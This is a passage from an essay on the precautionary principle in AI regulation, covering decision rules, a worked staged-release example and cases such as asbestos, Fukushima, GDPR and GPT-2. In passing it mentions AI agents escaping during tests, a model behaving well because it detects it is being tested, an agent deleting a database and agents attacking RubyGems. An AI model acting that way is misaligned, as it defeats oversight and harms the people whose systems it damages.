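Some philosophers interpret precaution through maximin, a rule from decision theory that says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive for risks that are foreseeable but uncertain. But it can lead to very timid choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a second option is worth 15 and 5. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if there is a 99% chance of the scenario in which the second is worth 15 rather than 7.

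The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He borrowed his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. A decision-maker should choose by the worst case only if:

- nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure;
- the decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
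- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Cutting off a new AI agent's internet access during tests seems to satisfy these conditions. Its developer cannot reliably estimate the chance of an escape, loses fairly little by testing more slowly, and could face unacceptable damage if the agent escaped, which the incidents of 2026 show is a realistic possibility. A worldwide halt to AI development is much harder to justify this way. It could delay medical treatments that many people care deeply about, so it fails the second condition unless the feared outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Whether human extinction is such an outcome is a moral question that better forecasts would not settle.

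Steel objects that these conditions describe easy decisions. Almost any sensible rule recommends a cheap measure that is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, and the case for maximin gives no guidance when the measure is expensive or unreliable. The philosopher Clarke likewise thinks Gardiner's restrictions remove the paradox but cover far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution have in mind. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than any one rule. These criticisms are convincing against maximin as a general theory, but a rule for easy cases still has some use because companies and governments sometimes neglect cheap precautions.

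A milder alternative to maximin gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for this kind of caution than aversion to unknown probabilities. If that is right, people could have reason to be cautious about a powerful AI model even after scientists had agreed on the probabilities.

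### Steel's consistency test

Steel answers the dilemma with a more exact idea of proportionality. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he builds each version of the principle from a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. The version must be consistent, meaning that the same harm and standard of evidence must not also count against the precaution. It must also be efficient, meaning that the regulator picks the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. To find a suitable version, the regulator sets a safety target, then uses the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

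Suppose a regulator wants to prevent cyberattacks that shut down hospitals and accepts laboratory tests as evidence. A total ban on models that find security flaws would be inconsistent, because laboratory tests also show that hospitals would miss dangerous flaws without them. Giving hospitals and software companies access three months before everyone else could be consistent, provided there is no comparable evidence that early access would itself lead to such attacks. If a six-week head start would protect hospitals equally well with fewer drawbacks, the regulator should choose six weeks.

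This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, since the regulator gets definite advice and considers the dangers of its own measure, but the advice may still not be sensible. Officials still have to decide which harms count, and the efficiency requirement compares precautions with one another, not with doing nothing. A three-month delay could pass both tests and still harm the public more than the attacks it prevents would. The legal test of proportionality would rule out such a delay, because it also requires that a measure's burdens not outweigh the value of its aim.

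### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defended two limited precautionary principles. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he thinks they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and regulators may be unable to assign probabilities.

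Sunstein still rejects a general principle against uncertain harm, so this is less of a reversal than it may seem. His catastrophic version could support precautions against an AI-assisted pandemic, but not against a biased hiring tool. It also does not fully remove the original problem. If an AI model might help a terrorist make a pathogen and might also help scientists stop one, allowing or restricting the model could each lead to catastrophe, and a regulator has to compare the two risks.

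### The ruin argument

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his colleagues argue that ordinary comparisons fail for the most extreme harms. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), they argue that an action with a suspected risk of severe public harm should not go ahead without near-certainty that it is safe. They apply this strict rule only to ruin, a loss from which a whole system can never recover. A gambler who loses everything, for example, can't win it back because he has nothing left to bet.

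Their first argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. If taking an action with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing ruin seems reasonable once, the same reasoning would justify taking it again. The chance of surviving *n* such actions is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 actions, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000.

They also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Doubts about the science are then a reason for more caution, because an uncertain forecast leaves a greater chance of disaster.

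Taleb and colleagues think the precautionary principle applies where harm can spread through a whole system and has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a single event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has a fat tail because one person can own more than billions of others, while body weight has a thin tail because no one weighs as much as ten average adults. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because its accidents are local and well studied, but include genetically modified crops because they can spread and crossbreed with wild plants.

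They answer the paralysis objection the same way. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the harm doesn't spread to everyone else, so no one needs the precautionary principle to cross a road. They criticise Sunstein for failing to distinguish local harm from global ruin. They also warn against fighting a threat with new interventions, since these can have systemic side effects. They prefer to remove the dangerous activity or put up barriers that stop damage from spreading. For AI, this would favour isolating test systems over building a powerful AI to police the others.

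The repetition argument depends on the risk staying roughly the same. If developers halved the risk with each new model, starting at one in ten thousand, the total risk over an endless series of models would never exceed two in ten thousand. The argument is therefore strong when developers release ever more capable models with the same safeguards, and weaker when safeguards improve faster than the danger grows.

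Treating extinction as infinitely bad is less useful, because it makes a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction no better than an even chance. It also brings back the paralysis, because if going without advanced AI slightly raises the chance that a pandemic or an asteroid wipes out humanity, that option has infinite expected harm too. Taleb and colleagues could reply that some probabilities are practically zero and that natural dangers have a long record of not ending life. That reply helps with asteroids but not with engineered pandemics, which are not natural dangers.

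### Does AI meet the conditions for ruin?

Some AI harms are clearly systemic. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws on 86 papers to identify 13 categories of systemic risk, including loss of control. AI failures could also plausibly spread, since thousands of companies may run copies of the same model with the same flaws. But in that paper, as in the EU AI Act, "systemic" covers large-scale harm to a society or an economy, which falls well short of ruin. For example, the taxonomy includes structural discrimination, which a society can still correct.

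AI harms vary in how reversible they are. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup. Published model weights stay public, but the damage from their release may still be limited. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would certainly count as ruin.

It is hard to know whether the distribution of AI harms has a fat tail. The AI incidents on record are mostly small, but as Taleb and colleagues point out, the decades before the 2008 financial crisis also looked stable. Their argument is a good reason not to be reassured by a short safety record, but it is not evidence that a misbehaving agent could cause extinction. They also do not think that merely imagining a disaster is enough to justify precaution, and write of a "genuine" risk of ruin.

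The ruin argument therefore applies to a few extreme AI scenarios if those scenarios are realistic, which sceptics dispute. It does not apply to most of what AI laws regulate, such as hiring, credit scoring and ordinary fraud. It also fits badly with the worry that AI might gradually weaken institutions through many small disruptions, because Taleb and colleagues believe systems usually recover from small shocks without accumulating damage.

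### The innovation principle and the two regulatory errors

Since 2013 the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, a group of industrial companies, has promoted an "innovation principle" in response to the precautionary principle. Under this principle, EU institutions should fully assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. Some critics see it as a lobbying tool for weakening precaution. In *Between Permission and Protection*, the law scholars Larouche and Yu (2025) describe protective and permissive approaches to new technology as long-standing rivals.

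In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a Lancaster University working paper, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) argues that the weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible. A regulator can restrict a harmless product and deprive the public of its benefits (a type I error, or false alarm), or permit a harmful one (a type II error, or missed hazard). In Kaivanto's reading, the weak innovation principle is that officials should fully count the losses from false alarms, and weak precaution is that they should not wait for certainty when a missed hazard would do far more harm than a false alarm.

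Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. The regulator starts with a critical ratio:

**critical ratio = (probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a missed hazard)**

The strength of evidence a regulator needs to restrict a product depends on how likely the product was to be harmful before testing and how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a product is harmful. If a missed hazard and a false alarm are equally bad, the regulator should restrict the product only if a harmful product would be at least 9 times as likely as a harmless one to produce the test results. If a missed hazard is 90 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to 0.1, so the regulator should restrict the product even if the results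 are somewhat reassuring.

When the ratio is extremely low, practically no scientific result could change the decision, so the regulator has no reason to wait for another study. Kaivanto treats this as a red light and, for the same reason, an extremely high ratio as a green light. Between these extremes, new evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. If tests cannot distinguish harmful products from harmless ones at all, there is no useful middle range, and the decision depends only on whether the ratio is above or below one.

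The costs must also include harm that the precaution itself causes. Kaivanto gives the example of the chemicals that replaced chlorofluorocarbons, some of which were toxic to laboratory animals and some so expensive that they slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Including such effects makes a red light less likely but still possible. The model can therefore account for Sunstein's point that there are risks on all sides and still allow a decision.

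An irreversible decision also gives up the chance to use what people learn later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a developer wants to build on wilderness, waiting has a value beyond that of the wilderness itself, because society can still build later if preservation turns out to be worth little, but it cannot undo the building. Economists call this option value. Christian Gollier and colleagues later found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early limits if people will learn more over time, although the result depends on assumptions about how people respond to future risk.

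Kaivanto sees regulatory sandboxes as a practical use of these ideas. In a sandbox, companies try out products under supervision for a limited time and with few users, which limits the harm from a missed hazard while everyone learns. The OECD similarly recommends using the results of experiments and gradual expansion to inform new rules. But Kaivanto thinks such sandboxes are unsuitable for general-purpose models, because no one can list all their uses and work out how much harm each error would do.

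That is a serious limit, since these are the models whose risks people find hardest to estimate. Kaivanto also concedes that opposing interest groups would dispute every number in the formula. He argues that precaution still adds something, even if it only means counting costs properly, because many scientists use a fixed threshold that limits false alarms to 5% however much a missed hazard would cost. Precaution corrects for this, though he accepts that it would be unnecessary if all scientists and policymakers combined probabilities with costs.

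The strong forms of the two principles remain incompatible. Some supporters of the innovation principle want to permit new technology unless there is a compelling case that it will do serious harm, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it rather than on its developers. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that whether regulation helps or hinders innovation depends on its circumstances and design. If so, neither strong form is a safe guide.

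### A worked example: full or staged release

Suppose a developer can release a new AI agent to everyone at once or in stages, beginning with a few customers and limited permissions. Full release brings the public a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but causes a one-time loss of 200 if the agent has a hidden hazard. The probability of the hazard is *p*. Staged release brings a benefit of 6 per period and is safe.

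The first stage may reveal whether the hazard is real. If it isn't, the developer releases the agent fully in the second period and the public gains 10. If it is, the agent stays restricted and the public gains 6. Staging is then worth 6 + 10(1 − *p*) + 6*p*, or 16 − 4*p*.

| Option | Value without a hazard | Value with a hazard | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 20 | −180 | 20 − 200*p* |
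| Staged release that reveals the truth | 16 | 12 | 16 − 4*p* |
| Staged release that teaches nothing and continues | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Staging is better when *p* is above about 2% if the developer learns the truth from the first stage, but only above 4% if the developer learns nothing. The chance to learn is worth 4(1 − *p*), the difference in value between the two versions of staging, and it roughly halves the probability needed to justify caution. Delay without learning is a bad policy. A developer who staged the release for one period, learned nothing and then released the agent anyway would get 16 − 200*p*, which is always 4 less than releasing it at once.

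Kaivanto's formula gives the same thresholds. When staging reveals the truth, the loss is 4 from a false alarm and 192 from a missed hazard, or 48 times as much. Without any test results, the regulator should choose staging once the odds of a hazard exceed 1 to 48, which is again a probability of about 2%.

Now suppose credible experts put the probability between 0.5% and 10%. At 0.5%, full release is worth 19 and staging with learning about 16. At 10%, full release is worth nothing and staging is still worth 15.6. A regulator could average the estimates, but the better option would depend on how they were weighted. If half the experts say 0.5% and half say 10%, the average is 5.25% and staging wins. If nine in ten say 0.5% and the other says 10%, the average is 1.45% and full release wins.

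Maximin leads to staging, because the worst outcome is 12 under staging and −180 under full release. Minimax regret also leads to staging. This rule means working out how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, then choosing the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. A regulator can lose at most 4 with learning, or 8 without, by staging a harmless agent, but up to 192 by releasing a dangerous one.

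### Which assumptions carry the result

The size of the harm matters most. If it were 20,000 instead of 200, staging with learning would be the better choice whenever the probability of harm exceeded about 0.02%, so an enormous loss can justify a great deal of caution without being infinite. If the harm were only 40, the probability would have to exceed 11%. Even the most worried expert would then prefer full release, but maximin and minimax regret would still favor staging. Rules that ignore probabilities can therefore lead to a choice that every expert would reject, which is a good reason not to use them without restrictions like Gardiner's.

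Learning is almost as important. If the first stage catches a real hazard only four times in five and never raises a false alarm, the threshold rises only slightly, to about 2.6%. But the stage could be nearly worthless if a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Tight restrictions also raise the threshold. If they meant that staging yielded only 2 per period, the threshold with learning would double to about 4%.

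The example also counts losses that the developer could not afford. If the developer received all the benefits but could pay at most 50 of the 200 in damages, it would prefer full release at any probability below about 9%, while the public would be better off with staging at any probability above 2%. There is a case for a legal duty to stage the release when the probability is between these figures, even if the developer calculates correctly.

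### If staging is unsafe or a rival releases anyway

Staging may not prevent the harm, because someone might steal the agent during the trial or a rival might release an equally dangerous one. If a real hazard could still cause the full loss of 200 despite staging, the thresholds change as shown below. This assumes that a rival's release causes the same loss whether or not the developer also releases its agent.

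| Chance that the harm occurs despite staging | Staging with learning is better when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 98% or more | No probability is high enough |

Once this chance is above 78%, even the expert who puts the hazard at 10% should prefer full release.

Worst-case rules work badly when safeguards are imperfect. Suppose that, if the hazard is real, staging still leaves a 10% chance of the harm. The worst outcome of staging is now −188, slightly worse than that of full release, so a regulator using maximin would choose full release over staging, even though staging removes nine-tenths of the danger. If the regulator can also ban the agent, at a value of zero, maximin and minimax regret both lead to a ban, even though every expert in the range would value staging at more than 13.

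A more reasonable rule is to calculate each option's expected value using the most pessimistic credible probability, here 10%. This leads to staging in the original example and when staging is imperfectly safe, and to full release when the harm is only 40. But it gives the most worried expert a lot of power, so the regulator needs a good way to decide who is credible.

When two companies compete, each one's best choice also depends on the other's. Suppose *p* is 5% and each company takes the whole harm into account. Each gets 15.8 if both stage their releases and 10 if both release fully. But a company that stages while its rival releases fully gets only 5.8, so each has a reason to release fully if it doesn't trust the other to stage. A duty that binds both removes this reason. If the market also rewards whoever is first, as in the models of AI races that Kaivanto cites, a company may want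 to release fully even when it expects its rival to stage.

Such a duty only works on companies within the law's reach. Developers often argue that a foreign competitor will release a similar model anyway. The table shows that this can be a good argument, but it assumes that a second release adds no harm. That may be true of two equally capable models with published weights, but it is much less likely for two agents that could each damage their own customers' systems. If each release would cause its own separate loss of 200, the rival's decision doesn't affect the comparison, and the threshold goes back to about 2%.

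## What has precaution cost and prevented in practice?

Decades of experience with precaution in other fields show that acting late and acting early can both do serious harm. Governments let workers die from asbestos for most of a century after the first warning, while Japan's closure of its nuclear plants may have caused deaths by raising electricity prices. But researchers picked most of these cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often precaution does more good than harm. There is much less evidence on AI rules, partly because most of them are so new.

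### Asbestos, from first warning to ban

The two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) is the best-known collection of cases of late action. For the first volume, the European Environment Agency asked specialists in each hazard to date the early warnings, work out how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* covers one of the longest of these cases.

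In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said he was the last survivor of the ten people in his workroom. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. That year Murray told a British government inquiry that factories were now making considerable efforts to control the dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Nobody checked what had happened to the patient's nine colleagues. British officials looked at asbestos again in 1917 and found too little evidence to act, but by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

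In 1930 a government study of 363 workers gave strong evidence that asbestos caused the lung disease asbestosis. It found the disease in a quarter of them, and in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust rules the next year, but they covered only parts of manufacturing, and the authorities brought only two prosecutions before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-term workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, and could trace all but two to asbestos. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but Britain did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1998, and the EU did so in 1999. Gee and Greenberg expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over the following decades.

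Gee and Greenberg also cite a study funded by the campaign group Greenpeace Netherlands, which estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of 52,600 expected victims and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs. By 1965 most experts already agreed that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so the estimate measures the harm from ignoring proof rather than from a lack of precaution. Precaution would have mattered most between 1898 and 1930. Gee and Greenberg think officials could have surveyed workers' health and dust exposure in those years, which would have cost little and strengthened the case for controls much sooner.

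The slow onset of the diseases also helped the industry. They appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, and by then factories had usually reduced their dust. Each generation of managers could therefore say that the danger was over, and it took another few decades to check that claim.

Every case in the 2001 volume was a hazard that turned out to be real. The outcomes were known by 2001, but an official in 1898 did not know them, and Deane had named asbestos as only one of four dangerous dusty trades that year. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The 2013 volume is a little more balanced. Five of its stories show the benefits of acting quickly, according to PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk.

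### How often are alarms false?

The 2013 volume also includes a review of false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. It draws on a search that they and a colleague published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation. Most came from four publications, several by well-known critics of environmental rules. The researchers also interviewed people in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks.

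They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before.
- In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
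- In 1977 it required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- For about twenty years from the late 1960s, American regulators held back approvals for irradiating food to kill bacteria.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which two of the critics had dismissed. In another third, the science was unsettled. In the rest, the authorities had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or a measure against one risk threatened to increase another.

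Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but this goes further than their evidence because the 88 complaints are not a random sample of precautionary measures. They also judged the cases themselves, though they relied on reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. Their publisher, the European Environment Agency, has a clear position too. *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same volume, blames opposition to the principle on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence.

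The definition also keeps the number low, because a pointless rule does not count as a false alarm while scientists still disagree. If we count only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks, about one alarm in eight was false. Some of the unsettled cases might also be classified differently now. Hansen and Tickner listed mobile phones and brain cancer as unsettled, but a 2024 review for the WHO found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

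The swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 shows the harm a false alarm can do. One soldier had died of a virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford's advisers unanimously backed vaccination. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December 1976, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others, and officials stopped the programme. The government had spent over $100 million on it, and the lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

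Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists believed at the time. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. If storing the vaccine had been workable, it would have protected the public at much less risk.

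Nitrites prevent botulism in cured meat but can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978, American regulators lowered the amount permitted in bacon and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, rather than banning nitrites. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the cancer-causing substances. Residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell by four-fifths without any loss of protection against botulism. The measure clearly reduced exposure, but that does not show how many cancers it prevented.

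### Deaths after Japan closed its nuclear plants

Precaution can also kill people when the feared danger is real. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan gradually closed all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, in places by over a third. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates from these price rises that people in those regions used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather.

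The economists estimated that there were about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in cities with 28% of Japan's population. They counted about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and none so far from radiation. They concluded that closing nuclear plants had contributed to more deaths than the accident. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Health Economics* under a milder title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021).

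Other researchers have studied summer deaths, because the government also asked people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, mostly because people used less air conditioning. EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year. But *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues) found that the danger from heat fell in the 15 prefectures that cut electricity use most. Before the earthquake, the risk of death there was 8% higher on very hot days than on ordinary summer days, compared with only 2% higher afterward.

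| Study | Season and years | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neidell and colleagues | Cold weather, 2011–2014 | Regions with larger and smaller price rises | More deaths |
| He and Tanaka | Mainly hot days, 2011–2015 | Regions with stricter and looser savings targets | More deaths |
| Kim and colleagues | May to September, 2008–2012 | Deaths before and after the earthquake, by how far electricity use fell | Fewer heat deaths where use fell most |

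Kim and colleagues did not study winter, so their result does not contradict the estimate of deaths from cold. They had only two summers of data after the earthquake, and in Tokyo the days with the largest electricity savings were not significantly more or less deadly. Still, their result is a reason not to treat any of the estimates as settled. People may have taken more care in the heat after 2011 for reasons unrelated to electricity prices.

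It is also hard to say how much of the harm came from precaution. The earthquake also wrecked conventional power stations, so some shortage would have occurred anyway. According to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*, the reactors closed for mandatory inspections and then had to meet new safety standards. Inspecting reactors after a meltdown is a response to a demonstrated danger. Keeping safe plants closed for years because others might fail is more clearly precautionary, but the estimates do not separate the effects of the two.

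Comparing the deaths with those from the Fukushima accident is also misleading, because closing the other plants could not undo that accident. The proper comparison is with the future accidents the closures might have prevented. Some of the deaths attributed to the accident also resulted from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution against radiation.

Even so, the studies by Neidell and colleagues and by He and Tanaka give a strong reason to count side effects in advance. The government could have paid for heating in poor and elderly households while the reactors stayed closed, which might have prevented many of the deaths and still allowed the inspections.

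### Apps and the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison for AI because it put new duties on software developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the law drove out about a third of existing apps and cut the launch of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much. In its model, the law eventually lowers consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them, by 32%.

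In a rebuttal published by the University of Oxford (2022), privacy researchers argue that Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was clearing out old and low-quality apps for the first time in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much the same as before.

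The rebuttal seriously weakens the claim about existing apps but is less convincing about new ones. Google's stricter checks may have blocked many copies of other apps, but then the number of successful apps should have fallen much less than the total. Apple's store is an imperfect comparison because the GDPR applied there too. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law probably did reduce the number of apps, but it is unclear by how much.

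The estimate also leaves out the value of privacy. Apps became less intrusive after the law, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

The GDPR is only partly a precautionary rule. Companies were already collecting personal data on a huge scale when the EU wrote it, so legislators could see the practice they were regulating. But it requires developers to build in protection before anyone complains, much as the AI Act does for providers. The finding about new apps is most relevant to the Act's high-risk rules, which could discourage a small company from launching a hiring tool. It has little bearing on the duties for models with systemic risk, because training a model with 10^25 operations already costs far more than the paperwork. Hobbyists, who had to comply with the GDPR if their apps processed personal data, don't train models at that scale.

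### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example of voluntary precaution in AI. The language model could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published only a small version in February, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

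By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda, but this only demonstrated a possible misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's writing was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the largest version already public, so holding back the full model gave very little protection.

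The delay kept the full model from outside researchers for up to nine months. In August, before the full release, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI used the time to study misuse and build a tool for detecting the model's text, so the delay produced some useful knowledge and probably did little harm.

The fears about GPT-2 now look exaggerated, and critics often treat it as a false alarm. But nobody can tell whether releasing the model in stages prevented any harm, because OpenAI did not release a similar model all at once for comparison. The episode does show that one company's restraint lasts only until somebody else can afford to build the same thing.

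### Has regulation slowed AI?

In February 2019, ten days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. They argued that restricting AI because of speculative harms would slow its development and adoption, and that the public would lose much of the benefit. They wanted governments to presume that most innovations do more good than harm and to add safeguards where necessary.

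If critics are right that precaution slows progress, strict rules should be followed by weaker investment and later products. Differences in investment between countries are weak evidence of this, because access to capital, computing power and large technology companies probably matters more than AI rules. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, far ahead of any European country, but the American lead predates the EU AI Act. Britain, which has no general AI law, attracted only $4.5 billion, much less than the United States even relative to the size of its economy. The evidence that privacy law can put off investors is stronger. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that after the GDPR, venture capital for young European technology companies fell compared with that for American ones.

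European users have had to wait for some products. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024, after the Irish privacy regulator questioned its plan to train models on users' posts, and launched it there in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones, and blamed EU competition law. Neither delay came from the AI Act, and companies that dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate the delays it causes. Government action has also interrupted access in the US, where an intervention in 2026 took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days.

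Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023, which created something closer to an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians quickly got around the ban with tools that hide a user's location, so the study can't show what a lasting restriction would do.

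The effects of the main AI laws are much harder to measure. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how they work in force. Companies may already be changing their plans because of them, but it would be difficult to separate that from their reaction to late standards and a moving deadline. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since August, which is too little time for a convincing estimate of their effect on investment.

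It is also hard to tell whether the rules have made AI safer. Large developers now publish safety frameworks in California and report to the AI Office in Brussels. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks by May 2024, before either law existed, so the laws cannot be the only reason for them. OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems nine months after the EU's duties on these developers began. The duties therefore do not prevent every incident, though they may have prevented some.

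So far, Castro and McLaughlin are right that rules can delay products, and probably right that they discourage some small companies. Their larger claim is unproven. The most advanced models improved very quickly in 2025 and 2026 while the first duties on them were taking effect, although they might have improved faster without the rules. The December 2027 deadline could provide better evidence, because hiring tools launched shortly before it will not be subject to duties that apply to similar tools launched afterwards. A study would have to account for companies that rushed their launches to avoid the rules.

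### From asbestos to software

AI develops much faster than the hazards in the environmental cases, which weakens the case for precaution in some ways and strengthens it in others. A worker who breathed asbestos dust might fall ill 40 years later, but a company can discover within hours that an agent has deleted its database. When harms show up that quickly, a regulator can often start with light rules and tighten them later. But AI products also change quickly. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* reports the European Environment Agency's concern that by the time evidence of harm is clear, developers have modified the technology and can again claim it is safe. An AI company can make that claim with every new model, whereas asbestos manufacturers could make it about once in a generation. Such frequent changes are a good reason to require continuous testing, but they don't show that any particular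 model is dangerous.

The benefits of AI are also much wider than those of asbestos. Mineral wool was already insulating many American oil refineries in the 1940s and 1950s, and most other uses of asbestos had substitutes by the 1970s, so an earlier ban would have done society fairly little harm. In this respect AI is more like electricity, which has so many uses that a shortage can do harm far from the power station. The OECD imagines a regulator who had to decide whether to approve the first steam engine and already knew about global warming. The regulator might have banned it, which would have prevented both the damage to the climate and most of the later rise in living standards.

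The comparison with electricity is weaker for a rule about one model, because if a developer has to delay its newest system for three months, its customers can usually keep using the previous one. A worldwide halt would be more like closing every power station of one type, and anyone who proposes it should estimate the side effects as carefully as Neidell and colleagues tried to.

The environmental cases are least helpful as a guide to regulating the copying of AI models. Asbestos spread slowly through mines, ships and factories, and governments had decades to stop it. Published model weights can spread around the world within hours, so any precaution has to come before their release.

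## What should trigger a preventive duty, and how heavy should it be?

Anyone who drafts a precautionary rule for AI has to decide how plausible a harm must be, which observable fact triggers the duty, how much the duty demands, who loses if the evidence stays inconclusive, and when the rule ends. OpenAI and Anthropic have already made most of these choices for their own models, so there is a short record of how some of the choices work in practice.

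### How plausible must the harm be?

Because a good writer can make almost any disaster sound credible, legislators can require anyone who proposes a preventive duty to explain step by step how the harm would happen, give evidence for each step, and say what finding would count against it. The evidence could be an incident, a test in realistic conditions or well-established theory.

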